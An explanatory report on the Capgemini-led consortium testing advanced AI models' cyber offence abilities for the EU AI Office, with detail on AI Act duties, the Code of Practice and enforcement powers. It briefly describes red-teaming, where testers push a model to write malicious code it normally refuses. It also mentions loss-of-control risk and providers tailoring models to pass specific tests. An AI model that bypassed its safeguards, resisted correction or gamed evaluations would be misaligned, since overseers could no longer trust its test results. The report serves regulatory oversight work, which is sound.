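# The Capgemini-led consortium assessing cyber risks of advanced AI models for the EU

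## What was announced in November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the French consulting and technology group Capgemini announced that the European Commission's AI Office had selected it to lead a group of outside specialists. The group will work out how advanced AI models could help people attack computer systems, and will test models for that ability when the AI Office asks. The AI Office supervises the companies that build the most capable AI models, which are covered by part of the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). It hires such groups for some of the technical work.

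In its press release, Capgemini (2026) describes the work as cyber threat modelling and risk assessment under the AI Act. A footnote identifies the contract as Lot 2 of EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, a public tender that the Commission issued in 2025 for six separately awarded contracts, or lots. The trade news site ITPro reported the award on 10 November in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026), which follows the release closely but not exactly.

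Capgemini has two partners, Wavestone and the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE). Wavestone is a digital and technology consulting firm. In January, Wavestone (2026) announced a contract to help build a reporting platform for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. LNE is France's public laboratory for measurement and testing. Capgemini is far larger than either, with more than 410,000 employees and revenue of €22.5 billion in 2025. According to the release, the three together have expertise in cyber risk management, operational security, AI evaluation and conformity assessment (checking a product against a set of requirements). The release does not describe how they will divide the work, though AI evaluation and conformity assessment sound like LNE's field.

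Woollacott wrote that the AI Office had set up the consortium. Capgemini said the office had selected it to lead one, which fits better with how a tender works, since firms team up and bid together before the buyer picks a winner.

### The terms in the announcement

Readers of Capgemini's release need to know some vocabulary from the AI Act. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. For example, the model behind a chatbot could draft a tenant's letter to a landlord and also answer customers on a bank's website, though no one designed it for either task.

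The Act attaches extra duties to the most capable of these models because of what it calls systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to such models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A flaw in a model that thousands of products depend on could cause harm in many countries at once, as contaminated flour from a mill that supplies thousands of bakeries would. A model good enough at hacking could also do wide damage even if only one customer used it.

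The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A supermarket is likewise responsible for its own-brand biscuits even if another firm bakes them.

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. It is the legal event closest to what the industry calls a release. A model can exist, and be very capable, for some time before customers in the EU can use it. Arguments about checks "before release" are about this period.

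The AI Office is Directorate A of DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. A recruitment call from the European Commission (2026) last summer mentions two of its units, one for AI regulation and compliance and one for AI safety. The office works much like a town's food inspectors, who do not cook or approve each dish in advance but can take samples from a kitchen and order the owner to change something. Unlike them, it also promotes the industry it inspects. The European Commission's page about the office describes a good deal of support for innovators, including a 2025 action plan to build up European AI. Capgemini's footnote on the office mentions its expertise and its promotion of AI, but not its supervision.

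Cyber offence risk, the subject of Lot 2, is the risk that a model enables attacks on computer systems or carries them out itself. Capgemini gives three examples of worrying abilities: finding vulnerabilities automatically, devising techniques to exploit them, and orchestrating large-scale attacks. A skilled human attacker can find vulnerabilities and devise ways to exploit them, but large-scale attacks have usually needed many skilled people, so automation could change those the most.

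### The four tasks

Capgemini lists four tasks: modelling new cyber offence risks, developing evaluation tools, designing technical compliance methods, and carrying out technical assessments on demand. The European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, which is the notice inviting bids and not the law, gives more detail. It lists services that five of the six lots share, though the Commission cautions that their scope varies by lot. Linking those services to Capgemini's four tasks is therefore an inference, although the wording matches closely in most places.

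Risk modelling comes first because the rest of the work depends on it. A risk model is a step-by-step account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, with estimates of likelihood and damage. For example, someone with little training might ask an AI model to examine a hospital's appointment software. The model finds a flaw, writes code that exploits it, and helps the attacker move from there to the patient records, which the attacker locks and holds to ransom. At each step the analysts ask how hard it would be without the AI model, how much easier the AI model makes it, and what would stop the attack anyway. Under the notice, contractors hold workshops on such questions with the AI Office and produce scenarios and thresholds. In this example, a threshold might be the point at which an AI model can complete every step without expert help. Choosing the thresholds is probably the most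 consequential part of the task, since it helps determine which test results should cause concern.

Evaluation tools are the tests themselves. For the hospital scenario, one might be a mock network with a known flaw, plus software that records how far a model gets. The notice calls for new tools that are private to the Commission, and for contractors to fit existing public tests into the risk framework. Private tests are useful because once a test is on the internet, its questions and answers can end up in the next model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill.

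The third task, technical compliance methods, is the vaguest in the release. Its nearest counterpart in the notice is a reference procedure for risk assessment and a template for reporting the results. If one tester gives a model a single attempt at breaking into the mock network and another gives a second model a hundred attempts and better software, their results are little help in judging which model is more dangerous. A common procedure would make results easier to compare by fixing such details in advance. It is unclear whether the consortium will also design methods for checking the tests that providers run on their own models. Capgemini's phrase could cover that, and the company says it will help the AI Office enforce providers' obligations.

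The notice mentions red-teaming and uplift studies as on-demand assessments. In red-teaming, experts try to make a model or its safeguards fail, for instance by getting the model to write malicious code it would normally refuse to write. An uplift study compares what people achieve with and without a model. Researchers might give two similar groups of computer science students the same practice network to break into, let only one group use the model, and compare how many in each group succeed. Uplift studies measure how much difference the model makes to a person, which a test of the model alone cannot do. They also take time and need willing participants, so it makes sense to buy them case by case.

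"On demand" also means that the release sets no schedule and doesn't commit the consortium to examining every powerful model, or any particular one. The AI Office, as the customer, presumably decides what to request.

The notice also lists regular briefings for the AI Office on new models, incidents and testing techniques, a service missing from Capgemini's four tasks. The briefings may still be part of Lot 2, since Capgemini says it will help Europe monitor these risks. The company also writes of mitigating them, but the four tasks offer less support for that. Contractors can tell the AI Office that a model is dangerous, but according to the notice, the Commission can request that a provider reduce the danger or restrict the model's availability, under Article 93 of the Act. Nothing in the release gives Capgemini or its partners any authority over a provider.

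### The claim about mandatory audits

ITPro wrote in the subheading above Woollacott's report that the programme "could lead to mandatory technical audits" before highly capable models go into use in the EU, which goes well beyond anything Capgemini announced. Such an audit would be an outside examination that a provider had to undergo before placing a model on the market. Capgemini's release contains no such prediction. It includes a remark that Europe needs robust and harmonised evaluation frameworks, but that falls well short of an obligation. Woollacott's account of the four tasks matches the release and does not involve compulsory audits either. The prediction is therefore best treated as ITPro's, and not as a plan that Capgemini or the Commission disclosed on 5 November.

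The announcement came after the Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that these powers include evaluating models and fining providers. A month earlier, the European Commission (2026) had stated that under the Act advanced models must undergo evaluation before reaching the EU market. Even with a new team of testers, compulsory audits may not follow. The Commission can choose when to use its power to inspect, and its earlier statement does not specify who must do the evaluating, so a provider testing its own model would fit the wording.

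Woollacott's ITPro report also says that the consortium aims to standardise adversarial testing, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and evaluations of offensive cyber ability. Capgemini made only the general remark about harmonised frameworks in its French release, but this addition is easier to accept than the earlier one because a reference procedure and a reporting template would roughly standardise tests.

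### What Capgemini left out

The release gives no value for the contract, although Capgemini described a separate EU cybersecurity contract, announced in December 2025, as a multi-million-euro agreement lasting four years. The only figures for the AI safety tender are totals for all six lots. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, written before bidding opened, put the total at €9,080,000. A copy of the later notice on a Romanian procurement site, licitatia.ro's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025), gives an estimate of €9,330,000. Lot 2 would be worth around €1.5 million if the lots were equal in value, but there is no reason to assume they are, particularly as the sixth covers software and cloud support while the others cover risk assessment. Either total is about 0.04% of Capgemini's 2025 revenue.

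The announcement also leaves out the contract's dates, and the other contracts in the tender offer only a rough guide. FAR.AI Staff (2026), in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, announced the three-year contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on 2 February. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* describes the contract on sociotechnical risks, which runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. If Lot 2 follows the same calendar, the consortium had been working for most of a year when Capgemini announced it, but if a three-year contract began in November, the work will last until late 2029. The start date matters because the abilities of models change within months. On the earlier date, risk models and perhaps some tests should already exist, while on the later one the workshops have barely started.

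FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, named three subcontractors in its announcement and described what each will contribute. Capgemini named no subcontractors, possibly because there are none.

Capgemini does not name any model the consortium will test or any provider, and it does not say what access the testers will have. Testing a model through the interface paying customers use is quite different from testing a version without its safeguards, which requires the provider's cooperation or an order from the Commission.

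The release also does not mention publication. The notice requires that newly developed tools stay private to the Commission, but this does not rule out publishing test results. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could serve as instructions, which is a sound reason to withhold it. That reason is much weaker for a summary of which models the consortium tested and whether they crossed a threshold. Without at least such a summary, people outside the Commission could not tell whether the assessments were rigorous, or whether the AI Office had asked for any.

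## The EU's rules for the most capable AI models, 2024 to 2026

The AI Office's power to act on the consortium's findings depends on about a dozen articles of the AI Act. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts began to apply at different times. Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under it since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026.

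The gap comes from Article 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. It applied the chapter on GPAI models from August 2025, but the Commission's investigative powers and the article on fines only from August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In the meantime, the AI Office received information from providers and talked to them about their risk management, in what the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues.

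According to a European Commission FAQ, the Act applies from 2 August 2027 to GPAI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This delay probably covers fewer dangerous models than it seems to, because providers often replace their best models and the newest ones are usually the best at hacking.

### Which models count

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the wording of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also place a model in this class if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

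Finding out what a model can do takes a lot of testing, and experts may disagree about the tests. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

Developers commonly estimate this figure by multiplying three numbers:

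training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The six is roughly the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token: about two to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, would require an estimated 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 10% below the threshold of 10²⁵. With 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The model would reach the threshold at roughly 16.7 trillion tokens, although its abilities would not change abruptly there. Later training also counts, because the Act refers to the cumulative amount. If the developer of the 15-trillion-token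 version used another 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train it on programming, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵.

A provider can do this calculation before training begins, which affects when it must notify the Commission. Article 52, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires notification within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of it becoming known that it will. The Commission may therefore learn about a model long before customers do. It must also keep a public list of models with systemic risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

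According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it.

Compute is a crude guide to cyber offence risk because it measures only how much calculation went into a model. A developer could use 10²⁵ operations to train a model that translates well but can barely program. A smaller model trained heavily on security problems might be much more useful to an attacker and still fall below the threshold. The Act addresses that second case by giving the Commission the power to designate models. In its answer on AI agents, the Commission writes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in designation. Both matter for hacking, since a model that can run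 software and react to the results needs much less help from a person than one that can only write instructions.

The contractors' findings could inform the decision to designate a model, before any question of breaking the rules arises. If the consortium found that a model below the threshold could get through a realistic mock network by itself, the Commission would have evidence for designating that model. A single cyber test would probably not be enough, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones on a wider set of criteria. The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, but in July 2026 it was still 10²⁵.

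### What providers of these models must do

All providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out four more duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

Providers must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing such as red-teaming. In a field this young, it can be hard for a protocol to be both standardised and state of the art. By the time testers have agreed on a protocol for measuring hacking ability, new models may complete its tasks easily.

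Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether those risks come from developing a model, placing it on the market or using it. To mitigate the risk of cyber offence, a provider could train the model to refuse certain requests, watch accounts for signs of an attack, or offer the strongest version only to customers whose identity it has checked.

Providers of the most capable models must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. An attacker's use of a model against a hospital would be a clear candidate for reporting, if it could be detected.

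The last duty is to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. This duty concerns attacks on the provider, but these can lead to the model-assisted attacks that Lot 2 covers. Someone who stole the parameters of a model that was good at hacking could run it without the provider's safeguards or monitoring, and the provider could not switch it off.

Article 55 leaves all this work to the provider, without requiring an outside examination of the model or anyone's approval first.

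### The Code of Practice

These duties are so broad that providers can't tell from them how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter is the longest and is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

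Providers that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with simpler ones. They also accept that they should evaluate a model throughout its life, not just in the weeks before launch.

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must analyse, which the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must analyse cyber offence even if it built its model for another purpose, such as writing emails. The chapter describes this risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, and gives automated discovery of vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits as examples.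 Capgemini's list of worrying abilities follows this description closely, so the company probably started from the Code.

Signatories have to write two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework covers how the company manages systemic risk in general. Signatories commit to creating it, putting it into practice and keeping it up to date, according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. For each risk, the signatory decides in advance what level it would accept. It then assesses the model and, if the risk is too high, adds safeguards and reassesses it until the risk is acceptable. For cyber offence, a company might decide not to release a model that can carry out a whole attack on a defended network unless safeguards stop ordinary users from getting it to do so.

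The chapter requires a signatory to confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. The AI Office then gets access to it within five business days.

The Model Report applies the Framework to one model. It describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the provider's reasons for concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must send it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. These deadlines do not give the office time to study the report or commission its own tests before release.

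According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, placing a model "on the market" includes making it available through a programming interface, a download or a cloud service. It can also include internal use, if the provider relies on the model for processes essential to a product or service it supplies to others. A company that used an unreleased model to run its customer service in the EU might therefore have to submit a report on it.

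Commitment 8 of the Code also requires providers to allocate responsibility within the company for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the management works. Because this requirement needed clarifying, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, offers a checklist for it. Knowing which executive is responsible would help the AI Office if the consortium found something alarming.

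Article 55 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, gives two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. BCLP attributes these deadlines to the Act, but Article 55 doesn't specify a number of days, so a provider outside the Code has only the vaguer standard to meet.

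#### Who signed

The Commission states that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. The list it published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to cyber offence. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, had argued in July that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

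A provider that refuses to sign the code must still comply with Article 55. If it follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request), it has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta therefore has to design its own way of proving what the signatories prove with a Framework and a Model Report. An independent test could be especially useful to the AI Office in such a case, because evidence from a method the company designed itself is harder to compare with other providers' evidence.

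Signing the Code makes it easier for a provider to present its case for compliance, but the Commission can still reject that case. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance only until a harmonised standard exists. It grants a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume a provider complies, for harmonised standards. In its explainer on the Code, the Georgetown research centre CSET writes that signatories also get this presumption, but the text of Article 55 doesn't support this.

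### The Commission's powers

The Commission describes the compliance dialogues as its first tool of choice and says the AI Office may use formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. Those powers range from monitoring providers to fining them, roughly in the order of the articles.

To see where a contractor fits in, suppose a provider sells a model in the EU and has told the AI Office that the model cannot break into a defended network without expert help. The consortium then comes to suspect that the model can do this without such help.

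#### Monitoring and complaints

*Article 89* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows the AI Office to take the actions needed to monitor whether providers comply, including whether they keep to codes of practice, without first suspecting a breach. The European Commission's tender notice mentions this article among the tasks that contractors are to support, and the regular briefings suit it well. In the example, the consortium might mention at a briefing that security researchers have been getting surprisingly good results with the model.

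Companies that build products on another company's model can also complain that the model's provider has broken the rules. The European Commission published *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) on 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began. Complainants must give their names, which may put off a small company that depends on the provider it wants to report. People with a professional connection to a provider can use a separate, anonymous whistleblower tool.

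The AI Office can investigate on its own initiative or at the request of national market surveillance authorities, according to Recital 162 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

#### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act also set up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a qualified alert, with the facts and its reasons, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. A simple majority of the panel's members must agree to issue an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 of the 60 would have to agree.

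An alert allows the Commission to use its other powers to look into the matter, but does not oblige it to act. Before using those powers, the Commission must inform the European AI Board, on which the member states sit.

Contractors cannot issue alerts. If the AI Office shared the consortium's suspicion with the panel, the experts could rely on it in their own alert, but the article does not give them a right to see a contractor's work.

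#### Requests for information

The threshold for requesting information is low. Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request the documentation that a provider must already keep, plus any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information for the panel's own work, if it gives good reasons. Each request must state its purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

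A good technical adviser can make a request more useful by suggesting specific questions. A broad question such as "How did you test for cyber risk?" will get only a summary. In the example, the consortium could suggest asking how many attempts the model had at each task, which software tools it could use, and whether the testers switched off its safeguards. Without these details, a provider could truthfully report that its model failed, even if it had given the model only one attempt and no tools.

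#### Evaluations

The European Commission's *Article 92* is the provision closest to the work the consortium will do. It allows the AI Office, after consulting the Board, to evaluate a model either to check compliance, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert. The office can investigate these risks without first requesting information under Article 91. The article does not explicitly settle whether the office can evaluate a model that is not yet on the market.

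The Commission may request access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. That access could cover a version of the model without its safeguards. Before requesting access, the AI Office can talk to the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

The Commission may also appoint independent experts who meet the Act's criteria to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. Winning Lot 2 does not seem to count as such an appointment, because the notice ties the contracts to Article 92 but describes them as technical assistance. The consortium might therefore run the tests itself as appointed experts, or AI Office staff might run tests that the consortium built. Either way, the results would become part of a formal evaluation, and the Commission could use them to justify much stronger steps.

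It could also learn a lot without Article 92, because anyone can buy access to a model on sale. However, providers' terms often forbid using their models to practise attacks.

#### Measures, up to withdrawal

Under Article 93, the European Commission may request measures from a provider where necessary and appropriate. It can request mitigation if an Article 92 evaluation has left it seriously concerned about a risk of this kind across the EU and the evidence supports that concern. In the example, the consortium's results would matter most at this point. A video of the model breaking into one mock network might raise concern, but repeated successes on different networks, with records of every attempt and a comparison with what people can do without the model, would do much to substantiate it.

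The Commission may also request that a provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article requires only that these measures be necessary and appropriate, so on paper the Commission could request a withdrawal without an evaluation. Such a request would be hard to defend in court without good evidence of some kind.

A provider that ignores a request under the article risks a fine. The provider can also offer its own commitments during a structured dialogue with the AI Office, and the Commission may then make them binding and close the case.

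The article lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which apply to GPAI providers generally, but this provision oddly leaves out Article 55. If a provider had skipped adversarial testing, the Commission could not use this provision to tell it to do the testing. The Commission would need to use one of the other provisions or fine the provider. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

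Recall is also less effective once the public has downloaded a model's parameters. The provider can switch off the model on its own computers, but copies will stay on other people's machines whatever the Commission requests. For downloadable models, a finding of dangerous cyber ability is therefore much more useful before release than after it.

#### Fines

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

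The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act's provisions, failed to answer an information request properly, refused access for an evaluation, or failed to comply with a measure under Article 93. In setting the amount, it must take account of commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Providers have other procedural rights, taken from the EU's general law on market surveillance, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024). If a case rested on the consortium's tests, the provider's lawyers and engineers would look for mistakes in them. They might argue that the mock network was unrealistically weak, or that no real attacker could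 make so many attempts. The Commission could point to the reference procedure in the tender to show that the testers had not made up their method for this one provider.

### What the 2026 amending law changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to simplify it, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or built into medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. These rules cover particular uses of AI, and postponing them does not change the duties of GPAI providers.

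The law amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, so the compute threshold and the four duties are unchanged. The Commission's online edition, which marks amended passages, shows no amendments to Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101.

The Digital Omnibus changed Article 56, on codes of practice, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows line by line. The Commission can no longer give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act (a binding decision that puts a law into effect). It now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. It can still impose common rules of its own if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

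The legislators' explanation, in Recital 41 of the amending law, counts against CSET's reading of the Code. It describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect and specifically states that they do not grant a presumption of conformity. Some drafting problems remain, though. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, and the recital cites Article 54(2), on providers' representatives in the EU, where its drafters probably meant Article 55(2).

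The larger change for the AI Office may be its workload. Under the amending law, it has sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI models, including when different firms in the same group develop the model and the system. It also supervises AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Under Recital 29, the Commission should give the office adequate money and equipment, and enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. Contractors can supply some of that expertise for a few years, but the office will need its own staff who can judge the quality of a contractor's tests.

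## The 2025 call for tenders and its six contracts

The AI Office started looking for outside testers in spring 2025, more than a year before the Commission could enforce the rules on GPAI models. As of 2 May, the Commission had only given advance notice of the tender, although MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025), a news summary of that date, described it as already open. The Future of Life Institute reported that the office would soon seek contractors and that interested parties could sign up to hear more.

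Bidding opened on 17 July and closed on 25 August at 16:00, according to *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025). A research group that first heard of the call from that report had 39 days, during the European summer holidays, to find partners and write a bid, while a group that had seen the news in early May had nearly four months to look for partners. This timetable suits consultancies, which employ people to watch for public contracts, although a nonprofit won the first lot.

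The office has its own technical staff. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that it had more than 140 employees in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The figures come from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, who added that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. So the office probably has enough people who understand hacking. But expertise in breaking into networks has little in common with expertise in pathogens, and the office may need some specialists for only a few weeks a year.

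Pay is probably another reason to use contractors. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the AI Act, said in 2025 that member states were losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies, according to the same Future of Life Institute newsletter. He was talking about national authorities, but the AI Office competes with the same companies for staff.

The Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology, is paying for the tender, according to WiredGov's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025). The European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025–2027* (2026) puts the fund's remaining budget for those three years at €3.2 billion. The €9.08 million tender is about 0.3% of that. The programme also sets aside €87.3 million, nearly ten times as much as the tender, for spreading the use of AI in areas like health care and public administration.

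### The six lots

Because the Commission divided the tender into lots, a team could bid for the work it knew and leave the rest.

A breakdown that circulated among possible bidders in summer 2025 gives a budget for each lot, which the official notice doesn't. Its figures add up to exactly €9.08 million. The largest amount is €2 million for cyber offence, about a third more than an equal share.

| Lot | Subject | Approximate budget | Winner | Duration |
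|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI | Three years |
| 2 | Cyber offence risks | €2 million | Capgemini, with Wavestone and LNE | Not announced |
| 3 | Loss of control risks | €1.8 million | Not announced | Not announced |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation risks | €1.2 million | Leader not announced; FAR.AI is a subcontractor | Not announced |
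| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with several partners | January 2026 to end of 2028 |
| 6 | Interface for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Not announced | Not announced |

The first four lots match the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice's safety chapter must analyse. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop a model, and harmful manipulation means a model influences people in ways that damage them or others. The fifth lot goes beyond the Code's list to cover sociotechnical risks, such as Werner's examples of societal disruption and the erosion of democratic processes. Since the Code doesn't require every signatory to analyse these risks, the office may get less material on them from providers, and the contractor's own work could matter more.

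Lot 6 is for software that the other lots could use. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools and reacting to what happens, so a list of questions is not enough to test it. To test whether an agent can break into a mock network, testers need a computer for the agent to work on, a program that passes its commands to that computer and returns the results, and a record of everything it did. The European Commission says the lot covers such an interface, software, support with cloud infrastructure, and a method for running many types of test.

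Building one system for five kinds of risk should save money, but if it arrives late, the cyber consortium may have to build a temporary substitute. SecureBio (2026), which assesses biological threats, lists building evaluation infrastructure for biology among its tasks in Lot 1, so at least one team is making some arrangements of its own.

### The services the risk lots share

The five risk lots share six services. Lot 1's members have published the most about their plans, which help show how some of these services fit together.

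The work starts with the risk modelling workshops, which produce scenarios and thresholds. The AI Office's participation helps because its staff may later have to explain the choice of a threshold to a provider's lawyers, possibly after the contractor has left.

The contractors then fit existing public tests into this framework. SecureBio will do so with its Virology Capabilities Test, among others. A score of 60% on a virology test, for example, is hard to interpret until someone has decided which step of a scenario the test covers and what score would be worrying. SecureBio also plans "human baselining", which includes comparing models with experts. A model's score of 60% would be much more alarming if experts averaged 40% on the same test than if they averaged 90%. The cyber consortium could make the same comparison using a public set of hacking exercises and a group of professional security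 testers.

Public tests won't cover every scenario, so the contractors also develop new tests that are private to the Commission. The notice does not explain why these must be private. One likely reason is to keep them out of training data. Another is that a provider has a motive to prepare its model for a particular test if it could lose access to the EU market over a bad result. It could, for example, train the model to refuse the exact tasks in the test while leaving the same abilities available to anyone who phrased a request differently. Attackers could also use a realistic cyber-offence exercise with working solutions for practice.

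Outside researchers cannot check a private test for mistakes. The test may also be hard to keep private, because when testers run it through a provider's ordinary interface, the tasks pass through the provider's computers. The provider would have to agree not to keep them, or the testers would need a supply of fresh tasks.

Each risk lot also includes a reference procedure for assessing risks and a template for reporting them. With five teams, a provider could face five different procedures for the same model unless someone coordinates the teams. The AI Office is the obvious candidate, since it takes part in all the workshops. Some differences would be sensible, because a test of hacking ability can be repeated hundreds of times at little cost, while an experiment on whether a model manipulates people needs new participants each time.

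The announcements also help clarify the vaguest of Capgemini's four tasks, designing technical compliance methods. Technopolis Group, which won a different lot, says it will design a "technical compliance toolkit" for sociotechnical risks. The two companies are unlikely to have chosen such similar words by chance, so the phrase probably comes from the tender's detailed specifications. Werner lists "technical support for AI audits" among the services in each lot, which may refer to the same task. If so, the contractors could help the office check the evidence that providers submit, as well as test models themselves. The word "audits" is weak evidence, though, because the notice's summary doesn't use it and Werner was writing for BABL AI, a company that offers AI audits.

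The remaining services are the on-demand assessments and the regular briefings. The briefings cover news of models and incidents, as well as elicitation techniques, which are ways of drawing out a model's best performance. The office needs to know about these techniques because a better one can make a model more dangerous even if the model itself hasn't changed. For example, if someone publishes a better way of splitting a hacking task into small steps, a model that failed a test in March might pass it in September, and the earlier result would be out of date.

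### The other winners

FAR.AI announced the first known award on 2 February 2026. Its partners in the CBRN consortium are SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN threats and Equistamp for building evaluations.

SecureBio had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It can presumably reuse what it learned there, and its existing tests will give the AI Office something to work with early on. But when several governments take advice from the same experts, they may all fail to test for a way of causing harm that those experts overlook.

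Technopolis Group announced its sociotechnical contract on 6 February. Its collaborators are TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice.

FAR.AI's announcement is also the best public evidence about Lot 4. FAR.AI will do red-teaming on harmful manipulation as a subcontractor, which suggests that the Commission had chosen a winner for that lot by early February. The announcement does not name the lead contractor. Nobody appears to have announced the winners of Lots 3 and 6. Lot 6 matters more for the cyber work, because the consortium would probably use the Lot 6 contractor's interface to test agents.

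### Why the cyber award came later

Capgemini announced the cyber award nine months after FAR.AI's announcement and more than 14 months after the deadline for bids. Neither the company nor the Commission has publicly explained the gap.

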